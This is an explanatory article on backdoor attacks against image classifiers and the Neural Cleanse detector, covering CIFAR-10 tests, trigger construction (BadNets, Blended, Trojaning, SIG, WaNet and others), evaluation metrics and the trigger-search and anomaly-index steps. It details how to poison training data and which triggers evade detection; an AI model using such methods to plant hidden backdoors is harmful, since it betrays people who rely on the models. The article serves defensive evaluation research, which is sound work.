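# Neural Cleanse and the standard backdoor tests on CIFAR-10: attacks, detectors and how to compare their results

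## What a backdoor is and what a CIFAR-10 test measures

A backdoor, or Trojan, is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one, but when someone adds the trigger to a picture, it gives the answer the attacker chose. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) described an early method for finding and removing backdoors in a trained model, and many others have followed. To compare these methods, researchers plant a few standard backdoors in small models and measure what each method finds or removes. They most often train the models on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs.

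Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor into a model that classifies American road signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on unaltered signs, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor, so a customer who checked the average on ordinary photographs would have noticed very little. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

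An adversarial example can look like a backdoor from outside, but only a backdoor requires a change to the model. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a clean model misclassifies it. The attacker exploits mistakes the model already makes, without touching the model or its training data. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". Researchers had already found universal perturbations, single patterns that make a clean model misclassify many different images, when Wang and colleagues wrote that an adversarial change works only on the image for which it was computed, while one trigger works on any image. Their contrast therefore does not always hold, and a pattern that pushes many images towards one label does not by itself prove that anyone planted it. For this reason, Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually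 small pattern can push images towards.

### The images and the test

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set holds 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set holds 10,000, 1,000 per class. No image belongs to two classes. For a backdoor test, this means that 1% of the training set is 500 images, each class is 10% of the set, and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, a little under 1%.

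A typical test starts with the choice of a trigger and a target label, the class that triggered images are supposed to receive. The researcher adds the trigger to some training images, trains a model on the mixture, and checks that the backdoor works and that the model still classifies ordinary images well. Then comes the defence, and after it a second round of measurements. (Some attacks have no single target. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues made every triggered digit come out as the next one up. The standard CIFAR-10 tests mostly use one target label, and the definitions below assume that.)

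### Poisoned images and their labels

If the attacker alters $M$ of the $N$ images in a training set, the poisoning rate is

$$\epsilon = \frac{M}{N}.$$

*SoK*, a review of 183 defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), gives this definition, but published percentages do not always follow it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images as 5% of the chosen label, which is about 0.5% of the training set. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies to the original training set and give their number as a percentage of that original set. On CIFAR-10, their "10%" would mean 5,000 extra images in a training set of 55,000, or 9.1% by the formula above. It is safer to compare the number of poisoned images than the percentages.

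In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target label. The training set might then contain a frog and a truck that both have the label "bird" and the same mark in the corner, and the mark is the easiest feature for the model to use to predict the label. High poisoning rates change the target class a great deal. If an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 at random in this way, just over half of the images with the target label carry the trigger.

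A clean-label attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Adding the trigger alone usually fails. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tried it on each CIFAR-10 class with a quarter of the class poisoned, and the backdoor worked on more than half of the triggered test images for only one of the ten classes. A bird with a mark in the corner is still recognisable as a bird, so the model can classify it without learning the mark. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the poisoned images slightly before adding the trigger, which made the bird harder to recognise and the trigger more useful for classification. Unlike a dirty-label attack, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 can poison at most 10% of the training images, because the target class contains only that many.

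A defender can use wrong labels as evidence of poisoning. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), label checks and clustering of a model's internal representations can expose dirty-label images, but clean-label images are far harder to detect. Turner and colleagues tested a crude check on a training set of 50,000 images, of which 100 were dirty-label poison. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The check missed most of the poison, but a person who looked through those 300 images would have known that something was wrong.

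### Three percentages

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to test image $x$, $y$ for the true label, $t$ for the target label and $T(x)$ for the same image with the trigger added. Clean accuracy is ordinary test accuracy:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = y\}}{\#\{x\}}.$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Robust accuracy is the share that still receive their true label:

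$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : y \neq t,\; f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{x : y \neq t\}}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{x : y \neq t,\; f(T(x)) = y\}}{\#\{x : y \neq t\}}.$$

The condition $y \neq t$ follows Turner and colleagues, who exclude test images that already belong to the target class. Other researchers do not always state whether they do the same.

Robust accuracy comes from *BackdoorBench* (2022), a benchmark suite by Wu, Chen and colleagues that runs many attacks against many defences. They note that ASR and robust accuracy can add up to at most 1. The sum is often lower because the model can also assign a triggered image to a third class. Suppose that a backdoored model receives 9,000 triggered images from the nine classes other than the target. It assigns 8,550 to the target label, 270 to their true label and 180 to other classes, which gives an ASR of 95% and a robust accuracy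 of 3%. After a defence, the counts are 450, 5,400 and 3,150. The ASR has dropped to 5%, which would look like a success in a table that reported only ASR. But robust accuracy is 60%, so the model still misclassifies two triggered images in five. Most of these errors no longer go to the attacker's target label, but the trigger may still cause them.

Clean accuracy helps detect a cruder failure. If a "repaired" model labels every image a truck, its ASR is zero whenever the target label is something else, but its clean accuracy is only 10%. Researchers leave clean accuracy out surprisingly often. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

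### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker only supplies data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an insider who slips images into a training set without knowing the rest of the set or the model's design. Adding about 50 images to a collection of some 600,000 face images was enough for an ASR above 90%. Tran and colleagues allowed their attacker more knowledge, including the network architecture and the training algorithm, but the victim still trains the model.

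An attacker who controls training has many more options. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a contractor to train a model or downloads a finished one. The contractor can poison the data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, and the customer checks only the accuracy on held-out images. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can also backdoor somebody else's finished model without its training data. They computed a trigger that strongly activates a few chosen neurons, generated substitute training images from the model, and retrained some of its layers.

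These assumptions determine which defences are possible. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can't search that data for poisoned images. Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for this situation, in which the defender has the model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power. Someone who trains a model on data gathered from strangers can also search the data or change the training process.

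Tests of the same attack can make different assumptions about what the attacker controls. Wu and colleagues class BadNets as a data-poisoning attack, in which the attacker can change only the training data. In the original BadNets experiments, Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the training, and in some cases they had to adjust the step size and batch size to make it converge.

### Three jobs for a defence

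Abad and colleagues sort defences by task. Some test whether a model contains a backdoor, some find the poisoned images in a training set, and some remove the backdoor from the model. Each task needs its own score.

A detector that decides whether a model is backdoored gives one yes-or-no answer per model, so testing it on a single model shows only whether that answer was right. A useful score requires a model pool, a collection of clean and backdoored models. The tester reports the share of backdoored models that the detector flags and, separately, the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. ASR is used only beforehand, to confirm that the backdoored models have a working backdoor.

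A method that searches the training data is naturally scored by the share of poisoned images it catches and the share of clean images it discards. Either score can make the method look better than it is. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a filter that discards 5% of the clean images loses 2,475 of them to find at most 500 poisoned ones. At a rate of 5%, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned images leaves 125 behind, and Turner and colleagues planted a working dirty-label backdoor in CIFAR-10 models with about 75. So the tester should also retrain a model on the filtered data and measure its ASR, as Tran and colleagues did.

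The three percentages are best suited to evaluating removal, where each is measured before and after the defence. The undefended ASR is essential because a final ASR of 5% means little if the backdoor worked only 20% of the time to begin with.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for every label, flags the model if one of them is suspiciously small, and then uses that trigger to filter inputs or repair the model. A researcher can score it as a detector or as a repair method, and the two scores measure different things. Wu and colleagues measure every defence in their suite by clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, so a high final ASR for Neural Cleanse could mean that it missed the backdoor or that it found the backdoor but repaired the model badly.

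### How the tests came to CIFAR-10

The attacks that now serve as standards did not begin on CIFAR-10, and neither did Neural Cleanse.

| Work | Data or models in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Handwritten digits (MNIST); US and Swedish traffic signs |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Faces from YouTube videos |
| Liu and colleagues, 2018 | Models for faces, speech, age, the attitude of sentences, and driving |
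| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Handwritten digits (MNIST); German traffic signs; three face datasets |

These groups measured success differently. Chen and colleagues had face-based door locks and logins in mind, so they accepted a prediction only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.85. Gu and colleagues reported how far the trigger lowered accuracy on the Swedish signs, without using a target label.

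Tran and colleagues were early users of CIFAR-10, with their own set-up. They chose a source class and a target class, such as airplane and bird, and marked source images with a single pixel, an X or an L, usually in a random colour and position. With 250 poisoned images, the model gave the target label to roughly 90% of the 1,000 triggered test images, all from the source class. A year later, Turner and colleagues applied the BadNets attack to CIFAR-10, using a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern in a corner. They said the original work had not closely examined how many poisoned images the attack needs, and found that about 75, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

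Wang and colleagues used a solid white square and poisoning rates of 10% to 20% for their BadNets tests. On traffic signs scaled to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels, the square measured 4 by 4. The founding papers don't specify which of these versions counts as "BadNets on CIFAR-10", and no official setting has replaced them. Wu and colleagues run their BadNets tests at five rates from 0.1% to 10%. The lowest rate in the Neural Cleanse experiments would come to about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, more than sixty times Turner and colleagues' 75 images.

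## Building the standard attacks: patches, blended images and watermarks

Most of the standard triggers have two parts, a pattern and a mask. The pattern is an image of the same size as the input. The mask is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and that number sets how much of the pattern replaces the original picture at that point. Wang and colleagues give this general formula for adding a trigger:

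$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ the triggered image, $m$ the mask and $\Delta$ the pattern. The indices $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $c$ is the colour channel (red, green or blue). Suppose a pixel has a red value of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern is white there, so its red value is 255. A mask value of 1 changes the 100 to 255, and a mask value of 0 leaves it unchanged. A mask value of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

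The mask norm is the sum of the mask over all pixels:

$$|m| = \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

An opaque pixel adds 1 to the mask's norm, and a pixel at opacity 0.2 adds 0.2. Norms from images of different sizes are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues' white square has a norm of 576 on face photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and 16 on traffic signs of 32 by 32, yet it covers a smaller share of the face photographs (1.1% against 1.6%). Summing the mask over the three colour channels also gives a norm three times as large as summing over pixels.

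### BadNets: an opaque patch

The BadNets trigger has a mask of 1 on a few pixels and 0 elsewhere. The smallest trigger Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a 28-by-28 image. They trained a separate model for each of the 90 pairs of source digit and target digit, and even the worst model gave the target label to 99.91% of the triggered test digits. Some filters in the first layer of their digit models seemed to only recognise the trigger, which suggests that a network has to learn little for this attack.

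BadNets also tested bomb and flower stickers on American road signs, in place of the yellow square. The attack success rates were 94.2% for the bomb and 93.7% for the flower, against 90.3% for the square. Every sticker was scaled to the size of the sign in the photograph, so the trigger had no fixed size or position in pixels. The CIFAR-10 versions are simpler because they put the same few pixels in the same place in every image.

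At least two such versions are in use. Turner and colleagues use a 3-by-3 black-and-white pattern. The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, specifies a pure white 3-by-3-pixel square flush with the bottom right corner.

The trigger's colour can matter because a clean image may already contain the trigger by chance. Gu and colleagues ruled this out for their digits by checking that the bottom right corner is always dark in clean images. But a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck against a white background may already have nine white pixels in that corner. Adding a white square would leave the photograph unchanged, so the backdoored model may treat the clean photograph as a triggered one. A black-and-white pattern is much less likely to occur by chance.

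### Blended: a faint image over everything

The Blended attack uses the same mask value, $\alpha$, at every pixel. Chen and colleagues mixed a whole second image $k$ into each face:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha k$$

For $k$ they used either a Hello Kitty cartoon or an image of random noise. They blended the pattern into faces from outside the training set, labelled the results as the target person and added them to the training data. The attacker can blend the pattern at low opacity in these training images, so that nobody notices it, and at higher opacity in the images that later activate the backdoor.

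With 115 poisoned images and the cartoon at a training opacity of 0.02, the ASR was 83% on test images blended at 0.2. A model trained with the noise pattern at an opacity of 0.2 had an ASR of 97.4% at a test opacity of 0.5, but only 53.7% at 0.2. An ASR for Blended is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives both opacities. Chen and colleagues also tried test images with the wrong pattern, and none of them received the target label, so the model had learned the particular pattern rather than reacting to any blended image.

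Chen and colleagues' best-known result, an ASR above 90% from about 50 poisoned images, comes from a different attack, in which they pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto each face. The mask is 1 on the glasses and 0 elsewhere, so this trigger is a large patch of the BadNets kind. In a hybrid version, they set the mask to 0.2 on the glasses during training and to 1 at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the ASR was again above 90% for the purple sunglasses, but it was 7.25% for a large pair of black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

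On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues use the Hello Kitty pattern with $\alpha = 0.2$. They class Blended, unlike BadNets, as an invisible trigger. However, Chen and colleagues could clearly see the cartoon as a watermark at that opacity, and only the noise pattern was still hard to notice. When a benchmark table lists Blended as "invisible", it is worth checking a few triggered images.

### The Trojaning Attack: a pattern computed from the model

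In BadNets and Blended, the attacker picks a pattern and the model learns to recognise it. Liu and colleagues started from a trained model and computed a pattern that already had a strong effect inside it. Their main example is a face-recognition network that identifies 2,622 people.

The attacker first chooses the shape of the mask. Liu and colleagues tried a square, the Apple logo and a watermark. The attacker then chooses one or a few neurons in a middle layer. Some neurons hardly respond to the pixels under the mask, so Liu and colleagues picked the neuron $n$ with the largest total weight, in absolute value, on its connections from the layer before. If $f_n(x)$ is the output of that neuron and $v$ is a high target value, the attacker adjusts the pixels under the mask to minimise

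$$\bigl(v - f_n(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The pixels outside the mask stay fixed. In one example, the procedure raised the output of the chosen neuron from 0 to 107. The same procedure left a randomly chosen neuron at 0.

The attacker now has a trigger but no training data. For each person in the model's classes, Liu and colleagues started with an average face and adjusted its pixels until the model classified it as that person with high confidence. Most of the resulting images did not look like the people, but they worked as training data. Liu and colleagues added each image to the new training set twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. Retraining the layers after the chosen neuron then linked that neuron to the target label.

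The choice of neuron greatly affected the ASR. On faces from the model's original data, it was 91.6% with the selected neuron and 47.4% with the random one. In another comparison, a trigger computed for a middle-layer neuron reached 100%, compared with 18.7% for a trigger computed directly for the target person's output neuron.

On the original faces, the results also varied with the mask shape, from 95.5% for the logo to 86.8% for the square and 59.1% for the watermark. On faces from another collection, all three reached 100%. Liu and colleagues attribute the watermark's lower score to the network's pooling layers. These layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so the signal from a thin shape spread over the whole image is more likely to get lost.

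Wang and colleagues tested two models that Liu and colleagues had shared, and measured ASRs of 99.9% for Trojan Square and 97.6% for Trojan Watermark. The watermark result is far above the 59.1% that Liu and colleagues reported, although both papers drew their test faces from the original data. Neither paper explains the gap. The shared model may have had a more opaque trigger, since Wang and colleagues give the square a mask norm of 3,481, exactly that of a fully opaque 59-by-59 square. The watermark has a norm of 3,598. Each norm is equivalent to about 7% of the pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

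Neither group ran this attack on CIFAR-10, and it is not one of the eight attacks in the 2022 version of BackdoorBench. A researcher who wants a "Trojan watermark" on CIFAR-10 can repeat the procedure on a trained CIFAR-10 model. It is much easier to shrink the published watermark, add it to some training images and change their labels, but that is BadNets with a bigger patch. The original pattern was useful because it strongly activated a neuron in one face model, and a new network trained on CIFAR-10 has no such neuron. Either procedure may appear under the same name in a results table, so the reader has to check how the researchers built the backdoor.

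### How large these triggers are

The table applies the formula to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels. The last column gives the most the trigger can change any one colour value on the scale from 0 to 255, which is the mask value times 255.

| Trigger | Pixels affected | Share of the image | Mask norm | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch, 3 by 3 | 9 | 0.9% | 9 | 255 |
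| Opaque patch, 4 by 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 16 | 255 |
| Opaque watermark, 7% of the image | about 72 | 7% | about 72 | 255 |
| Full-image blend, opacity 0.05 | 1,024 | 100% | 51.2 | 13 |
| Full-image blend, opacity 0.2 | 1,024 | 100% | 204.8 | 51 |

Both blends cover a far larger area than the watermark. The fainter blend has a smaller mask norm than the watermark, while the stronger blend's mask norm is almost three times the watermark's. Both blends rank last by largest possible change, behind even the 3-by-3 patch. A full-image blend at an opacity of 1/64, or about 0.016, would have the same mask norm as the clearly visible 4-by-4 white patch, but almost nobody would notice the blend because it could not change any colour value by more than 4.

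A trigger's visibility depends on its pattern as well as its mask. The Hello Kitty and noise triggers have identical masks at opacity 0.2, so they share a row in the table, yet Chen and colleagues could easily see one and hardly see the other. Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by its mask norm, so the norm matters more for this method than what a person can see. A plainly visible 3-by-3 patch can therefore be easy for it to detect, while an almost invisible full-image pattern can be hard.

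The 7% watermark loses some detail when it is shrunk to fit CIFAR-10. Reducing an image from 224 to 32 pixels across divides its area by 49, so the published watermark would have a norm of about 73. Any stroke less than seven pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel, so the text blurs into grey, with mask values between 0 and 1. A square can't cover exactly 7% of a CIFAR-10 image either, since 8 by 8 pixels covers 6.3% and 9 by 9 covers 7.9%.

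### The attacks usually added to the table

Benchmarks also include other attacks, mostly to test defences against triggers that are harder to see or do not fit the formula. The table lists five common ones.

| Attack | What is new about it | Labels of poisoned images | Attacker must control training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Distorts the image before adding a patch | Correct | No |
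| SIG | Adds a faint wave to the whole image | Correct | No |
| Sample-specific (SSBA) | Hides a message, which changes each image differently | Changed to the target | No |
| Input-aware | Generates a new trigger for each image | Changed to the target | Yes |
| WaNet | Bends the image slightly and adds no pattern | Changed to the target | Yes |

The 2022 BackdoorBench suite runs these five attacks as well as BadNets, Blended and a low-frequency attack. The low-frequency attack's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, smoothed to remove fine detail that a defender could easily detect. By 2024 the suite had grown to 20 attacks.

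**Label-consistent.** Turner and colleagues compute their distortion with a separate classifier. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they look for the change that makes the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible, within a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

The usual limit on the change to each image was a Euclidean distance of 300 over CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, or a typical change of about 5 per value. With 75 images changed this way, the ASR exceeded 50% for five of the ten target classes.

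In a table, "label-consistent" could refer to this attack with any of several triggers. The basic one is the 3-by-3 corner pattern. It almost stopped working when Turner and colleagues trained with random flips and small crops, as is common on CIFAR-10. A flip moves the pattern to the opposite corner, and a shift of two pixels in each direction can leave just one of its nine pixels in the picture. They therefore copied the pattern into all four corners, which makes 36 pixels and a mask norm of 36. They also made a faint version that adds 16 to each colour value where the pattern is white and subtracts 16 where it is black.

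The distortion can differ too. Wu and colleagues list settings for an adversarial attack, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 100 steps, but briefly describe another method, which moves the image closer, in a model's internal representation, to a triggered image of a different class. The code is a better guide here than the description.

**SIG.** Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left out the distortion and simply added a weak signal $v$ to some images of the target class. For handwritten digits, they used a ramp that grows slowly brighter from left to right. For German traffic signs they used a sine wave:

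$$x' = x + v, \qquad v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{w}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the strength of the wave, $f$ is the number of cycles across the image and $w$ is the image's width in pixels. The stamping formula cannot produce $x + v$ exactly for every image, because keeping $x$ at full weight requires a zero mask, and a zero mask adds nothing. SIG therefore has no true mask norm.

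An attacker who keeps the correct labels needs to poison many more images. On the digits, Barni and colleagues altered 20% to 40% of the target class, and the attack weakened rapidly below 20%. With 30% of the class altered and the same signal strength in training and testing, the ASR ranged from 49% to 73% across four target digits. On CIFAR-10, 20% to 40% of a class would be 1,000 to 2,000 images, or 2% to 4% of the training set. A benchmark that runs SIG at a poisoning rate of 0.1% alters only 50 images, or 1% of the class, so a low ASR would not be surprising even without a defence.

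Their traffic-sign results need more care because each ASR is an average over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, out of a possible fifteen. These averages ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the test signal. Barni and colleagues trained with a strength of 20, which they described as almost but not perfectly invisible. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues use the same six cycles but a strength of 40, twice the original.

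Li and colleagues published the **sample-specific trigger** attack in 2021. The attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and a short text string and produces a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. The trigger is the difference between the two images, and it varies from picture to picture. The attacker finishes this work before the victim trains anything, so the attack, like BadNets, needs only poisoned data.

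**Input-aware.** Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack also gives each image its own trigger, but the attacker trains the trigger generator and the classifier together. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, the mask has a density of 0.032. If that is the average mask value, the norm is about 33, between the 4-by-4 patch and the watermark, so the trigger can be small by the measure that Neural Cleanse uses. The attack is still difficult for Neural Cleanse, which looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, because it does not depend on any single pattern.

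**WaNet** uses a fixed warp as its trigger. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched slightly. No fixed mask and pattern can reproduce this, because the colour that moves into a pixel depends on the picture. For example, the warp leaves a patch of plain blue sky unchanged. The attacker also controls the training to keep other, similar warps from activating the backdoor.

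The last two attacks require the attacker to control training, so their results mainly concern people who get their models from somebody else. The results on BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA are more relevant to someone who trains a model on images from strangers.

### A recent addition

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) create a new attack by changing the labels rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants the trigger to turn trucks into birds without affecting other classes. If the attacker just adds the trigger to some trucks and labels them as birds, the model usually learns that the trigger means "bird" on any image, so triggered frogs become birds too. Yang and colleagues call this collateral damage. To reduce it, they also add the trigger to images of the other classes but keep the correct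 labels on those, which trains the model to respond to the trigger only on trucks.

Yang and colleagues tested this mixed attack with several kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They found it considerably harder to detect than ordinary dirty-label attacks. It also requires a different ASR calculation. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of trucks and 9,000 that are not birds. If the attack worked perfectly, the model would classify all the triggered trucks as birds, but no other triggered images. The ASR would then be 100% over the trucks but only 11% over all 9,000 images.

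## Running Neural Cleanse step by step

Before settling on reconstructing a trigger for each label, the developers of Neural Cleanse looked for backdoors inside the network. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, by one of the developers (Yao, 2020), describes two failed attempts. In the first, they switched off the neurons that responded least to clean images, on the theory that a backdoor's neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears. They switched off 78.1% of the neurons in one layer of a traffic-sign model, and clean accuracy fell to 60.4% while the ASR stayed above 82.3%. In the second, they looked for the last-layer weights that further training on clean images would change most, and checked whether most of these led to a single label. This worked on a digit model but failed on the traffic-sign model, where the trigger worked by lowering the scores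 of the other labels. Searching for triggers avoids this problem because it doesn't require guessing where in the network the backdoor is.

### The shortcut

Suppose an attacker has planted a 3-by-3 white patch in a CIFAR-10 model, with "bird" as the target label. Adding the patch turns every other picture into a bird, and the patch has a mask norm of 9. Some smaller change may do the same, but the smallest one can't have a norm above 9. A clean model has no such shortcut, so turning every truck, frog and ship into a bird with one fixed pattern should take a much larger change. Wang and colleagues write this as

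$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ is the size of the smallest change that sends images of every class to the target label $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the planted trigger.

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor. If the planted trigger works on every image, it is one of the candidates, so the smallest candidate cannot be larger than the planted trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption, which holds if the attacker chose a small trigger and reaching the other labels takes large changes to the images.

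Real triggers do not work on every image, so even the left-hand side is approximate. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that succeeds on at least 99% of images. Three of the four BadNets triggers in the 2019 experiments had an ASR between 97.0% and 97.4% on test images, so the planted trigger could fall below that threshold. The reconstructed trigger may then be slightly larger than the planted one.

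### Searching for one label's trigger

The search adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\bigl(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\bigr) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

In this formula, $X$ is the set of clean images, $y_t$ is the label under test, and $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is image $x$ after stamping with the mask and pattern. The function $f$ gives the model's predicted probabilities rather than its final label. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of $y_t$. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the label a probability of 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

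The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mask's size adds to the total loss. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an opaque pixel adds 0.01, so removing it lowers the total only if the average cross-entropy rises by less than that. The mask stays needlessly large if $\lambda$ is too low, and shrinks until the trigger stops working if $\lambda$ is too high.

No single value suits every label, so the program changes $\lambda$ as it runs. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, implemented the search in steps, each of which covers several small batches of images. With the default settings, it goes like this:

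1. Start with $\lambda = 0$, so that any trigger that works will do, whatever its size.
2. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, set $\lambda$ to a starting value that the user has chosen.
3. From then on, multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5 after ten successive steps at 99% or above, and divide it by about 1.84 (1.5 to the power of 1.5) after ten successive steps below 99%.
4. Whenever a step reaches 99% with a smaller mask than any before, save that mask and its pattern.
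5. Stop when $\lambda$ has gone both up and down and 20 steps have passed without a cut of more than 1% in the best norm, or when the steps run out.

If no step ever reaches 99%, the program returns the last mask anyway. An ineffective mask can therefore end up in the comparison between labels, and it is worth checking each label's success rate first. (The file also has a stray comma after the default multiplier of 1.5. Python reads the value as a list-like object and stops with an error, so users have to supply the multiplier themselves.)

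The search also doesn't guarantee the smallest trigger. It follows the gradient from a starting mask and pattern, and it can get stuck at a solution that no small adjustment improves. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) compared search methods on a normally trained model, using pictures of loggerhead turtles. The trigger from Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and had an ASR of 28%, while the trigger from Tao's own method changed 822 pixels and had an ASR of 70%. Different starting points can also lead to different masks for the same model, which the section on calculating comparable success rates covers.

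Anyone who runs Neural Cleanse today will probably use a newer version, because the original needs 2018 releases of Keras and TensorFlow. It was last updated in February 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Newer versions can differ in important ways. The one in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) fixes $\lambda$ at 0.02, allows 300 iterations per label and adds a small penalty for uneven masks. With a fixed $\lambda$, one label's trigger may finish at a success rate of 99% and another's at 90%, which makes their sizes harder to compare. This version also stops as soon as the model's average confidence in the label reaches 99%, possibly before the mask has finished shrinking. A paper that reports Neural Cleanse results should give these settings.

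### From masks to an anomaly index

The search runs once for each label, so a CIFAR-10 model yields ten masks. It usually finds a working trigger whether or not the label has a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) contains a CIFAR-10 example in which the trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, and the model duly classified the triggered images as airplanes.To decide whether one label's mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation. Let $n_i$ be the mask norm for label $i$ and $\tilde n$ the median of all the norms. The scaled deviation $s$ and the anomaly index of label $i$ are

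$$s = 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_i\, |n_i - \tilde n|, \qquad \text{index}_i = \frac{|n_i - \tilde n|}{s}.$$

Medians are useful here because one tiny mask barely changes them but could shift a mean and inflate a standard deviation. The constant makes $s$ comparable to a standard deviation. According to *outliers_mad function*, a manual page for the statistics language R, the constant equals $1/Q(0.75)$, where $Q(0.75)$ is the value below which 75% of a distribution lies. For a standard normal distribution, $Q(0.75)$ is 0.6745, so half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median. Dividing the median absolute deviation by 0.6745 therefore gives the standard deviation.

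Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The second condition excludes unusually large masks, which only mean that a label is hard to reach. A model's index is the index of its smallest mask, as in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022).

The developers released a sample run on a backdoored model that recognises 43 German traffic signs. The median norm is 64.47, the scaled deviation is 13.24, and the smallest mask, for label 33, has a norm of 16.12:

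$$\text{index} = \frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = \frac{48.35}{13.24} = 3.65$$

The program prints 13.24 as "MAD", but this number already includes the constant 1.4826. Multiplying by the constant again wrongly lowers the index to 2.46.

With these numbers, Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask's norm is below about 38, which is 64.47 minus twice 13.24. The highest index a mask below the median can have is the median divided by $s$, which is 4.87 here and would require a norm of zero. If $s$ is more than half the median, this maximum is below 2, so no label can be flagged, however small its trigger. The detector may therefore miss a backdoor even after finding its trigger, because the model's other masks vary widely in size.

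The scale of the norm doesn't affect the anomaly index. Some programs report the average mask value instead of the sum, or add up all three colour channels. Either choice multiplies every norm by the same number, which cancels out when the index is calculated. The scale does change the effect of a given $\lambda$, so copying $\lambda$ from one program to another can produce quite different masks.

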